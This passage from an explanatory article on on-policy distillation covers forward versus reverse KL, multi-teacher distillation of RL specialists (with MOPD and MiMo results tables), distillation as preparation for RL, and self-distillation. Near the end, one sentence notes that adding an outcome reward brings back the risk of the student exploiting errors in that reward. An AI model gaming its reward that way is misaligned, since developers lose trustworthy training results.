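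Suppose the teacher splits its probability evenly between two methods, and the student gives the second method only 0.1%. Forward KL pushes the second method's logit up by 0.499, while reverse KL pushes it up by 0.0069, about 72 times less. If the student gave one of the methods no probability at all, reverse KL would be only 0.69, while forward KL would be infinite.

This is why developers usually begin with SFT, which can introduce tokens that the student would never sample. In *VOLD* (2026), which transfers reasoning from text models to models that also read images, students with too little SFT were too unlike their teacher to benefit from its grading. So on-policy distillation often reduces imitation but doesn't eliminate it.

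Piskorz and colleagues found forward KL more dependable than reverse KL. Its average accuracy ranged from 71% to 73% across settings, compared with 35% to 72% for reverse KL. Forward KL worked well with text from either the teacher or the student, but reverse KL worked well only with the student's own text. The direction of KL and the source of the text are separate choices, though people often pair forward KL with teacher text and reverse KL with student text.

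### From one teacher to many

Thinking Machines traces the method to DAgger, which Ross and colleagues proposed in 2010. In DAgger, the student acts, an expert evaluates the situations the student reached, and the student trains on this feedback before acting again. Agarwal and colleagues brought the idea to language models in 2023 with generalized knowledge distillation, which can use text from the teacher or the student and allows several measures of the gap between the two models. In the same year, Gu and colleagues' MiniLLM used reverse KL on the student's own text.

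In 2026 the method became a way to combine several specialists. Reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and conversation together can make one skill improve at the expense of another. The Chinese company Xiaomi introduced multi-teacher on-policy distillation in *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026). It has three stages:

1. SFT on a broad set of demonstrations produces a shared starting model.
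2. Separate reinforcement learning runs turn copies of that model into specialists, one for each subject.
3. The starting model learns from all the specialists by on-policy distillation, with each prompt going to the specialist for its subject.

*MOPD* (Ma, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared this with other ways of combining skills in a model with 30 billion weights. The last column shows the average score across three subjects, on a scale where the starting model scores 0 and the specialists score 1.

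| Method | AIME 2025 | IFBench, following instructions | SWE-bench Verified, coding | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 45.4% | 42.7% | 35.8% | 0 |
| Specialists | 54.8% | 78.4% | 51.2% | 1 |
| RL on all subjects together | 52.7% | 75.0% | 48.8% | 0.882 |
| RL on one subject after another | 48.5% | 77.1% | 47.8% | 0.775 |
| SFT on the specialists' answers | 51.6% | 81.0% | 45.8% | 0.824 |
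| Multi-teacher distillation | 51.5% | 77.9% | 50.4% | 0.937 |

Multi-teacher distillation had the best combined score and the most even results, although joint reinforcement learning did slightly better on AIME 2025. Distillation reached the specialists' level in instruction following and coding with about 25,000 to 30,000 samples each, while joint reinforcement learning used 150,000 to 180,000. The distillation count excludes the samples used to train the specialists.

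The method also worked for MiMo-V2-Flash itself, which has 309 billion weights. The final model matched or beat the relevant specialist on five of seven benchmarks. On AIME 2025, for example, it scored 94.1%, compared with 93.9% for the specialist and 89.3% for the starting model.

Separate runs also limit the damage from instability. If reinforcement learning collapses while training the coding specialist, the developers can repeat that run without changing the mathematics specialist. But every specialist is still trained with reinforcement learning, so any of its failures can still occur. Stability also depends on where the teachers come from. Ma and colleagues found that training was stable when the teachers and student came from the same SFT model, and less stable with a stronger teacher from elsewhere.

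Other developers soon adopted the approach. Lambert lists DeepSeek V4, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra and the latest GPT models among those trained with it. DeepSeek used more than ten teachers and compared probabilities over the whole vocabulary, according to *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026). Smaller projects use it too. *Micius-Flash* (2026) describes a model for semiconductor engineering with four teachers, all trained by SFT without reinforcement learning.

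Grading the student's own text may not always be worth the effort. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) cites a comparison in which carefully tuned off-policy distillation matched the multi-teacher method, and averaging the specialists' weights recovered most of the gains. In Ma and colleagues' test, simple averaging scored 0.328, while a more careful merging method scored 0.857. Results like these seem to depend a lot on how much effort goes into tuning each method.

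### Distillation before reinforcement learning

On-policy distillation can also replace SFT as preparation for reinforcement learning. In *RL Starts before RL*, Dong, Zhu and colleagues (2026) prepared Qwen3-8B in different ways, using the larger Qwen3-32B as the teacher, and then applied the same reinforcement learning to each version. They repeated the test with models that also take images as input.

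| Preparation | Text, before RL | Text, after RL | Images and text, before RL | Images and text, after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5 | 51.9 | 58.8 | 61.7 |
| SFT | 37.8 | 47.5 | 52.9 | 61.3 |
| On-policy distillation | 37.0 | 59.2 | 60.7 | 63.0 |

In the text test, distillation barely changed the model's score at first, but after reinforcement learning the distilled model scored 7.3 points higher than the undistilled one. The two models had also started with a similar range of solvable problems. Given 64 attempts at each problem in a set of training problems, the distilled model solved 80.0% at least once and the undistilled model solved 80.4%.

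Dong and colleagues suggest that the distilled model had moved closer to the teacher's probabilities while still giving weight to alternative words. Its entropy at reasoning words was 1.05, about the same as before, whereas SFT had cut it to 0.24. The SFT model's first choice matched the teacher's slightly more often, but the rest of its probabilities matched less well. The explanation fits these measurements, but the researchers did not vary entropy separately to test it.

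SFT did worse here than no preparation, which seems to contradict the strong results for SFT-then-RL in mathematics. The starting model probably explains much of the difference. Qwen3-8B had already been through post-training, so demonstrations could improve it less than they would a base model, and were more likely to damage abilities it already had.

The choice of objective also mattered. In the test with images, reverse KL scored higher before reinforcement learning, 60.7 to 60.2, but forward KL scored higher afterward, 64.9 to 63.0. Training on the student's own text beat training on the teacher's text under both objectives. But Piskorz and colleagues found that the advantage of student text on harder arithmetic did not reliably survive later reinforcement learning.

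### Doing without a stronger teacher

A teacher model must have knowledge or skills that the student lacks. The usual ways of having it grade the student's answers also require its token probabilities, which many companies don't release, and a token vocabulary shared by both models. The developer of the strongest model in a field has no better model to use as a teacher and must first make one, typically by reinforcement learning. In *Beyond GRPO and On-Policy Distillation*, Xu, Sang and colleagues (2026) recommend using scarce checked problems for reinforcement learning on models that can discover better behavior, then using a teacher's token scores to pass that behavior to smaller models.

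A student can exceed its teacher if it also gets a reward for correct answers. MiMo-V2.5, a later Xiaomi model, adds the two signals, according to *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026):

$$A_t = A_t^{\text{teacher}} + \alpha A_t^{\text{outcome}}$$

If the student produces a correct solution to which its teacher assigns a low probability, the second term can outweigh the first. This also brings back the risk that the student will exploit errors in the outcome reward.

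Self-distillation needs no stronger model, because the same model is both teacher and student, and the teacher gets extra information in its prompt. Dilkes and colleagues trace the method to work by Askell and colleagues in 2021, who used a prompt to make a model better behaved and then trained it to behave that way without the prompt. Newer versions may show the teacher a correct solution. Suppose the student gives the right next step a probability of 5%, but the same model gives it 70% after reading the solution. If the student samples that step, the advantage of that step is $\log(0.70/0.05) \approx 2.64$.

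The solution in the teacher's prompt is still a demonstration, but the student never has to copy its wording. The model must also be able to use the solution to judge a different attempt. Dilkes and colleagues instead directed exploration with general instructions, which require no solutions but helped only the smaller of the two models tested.
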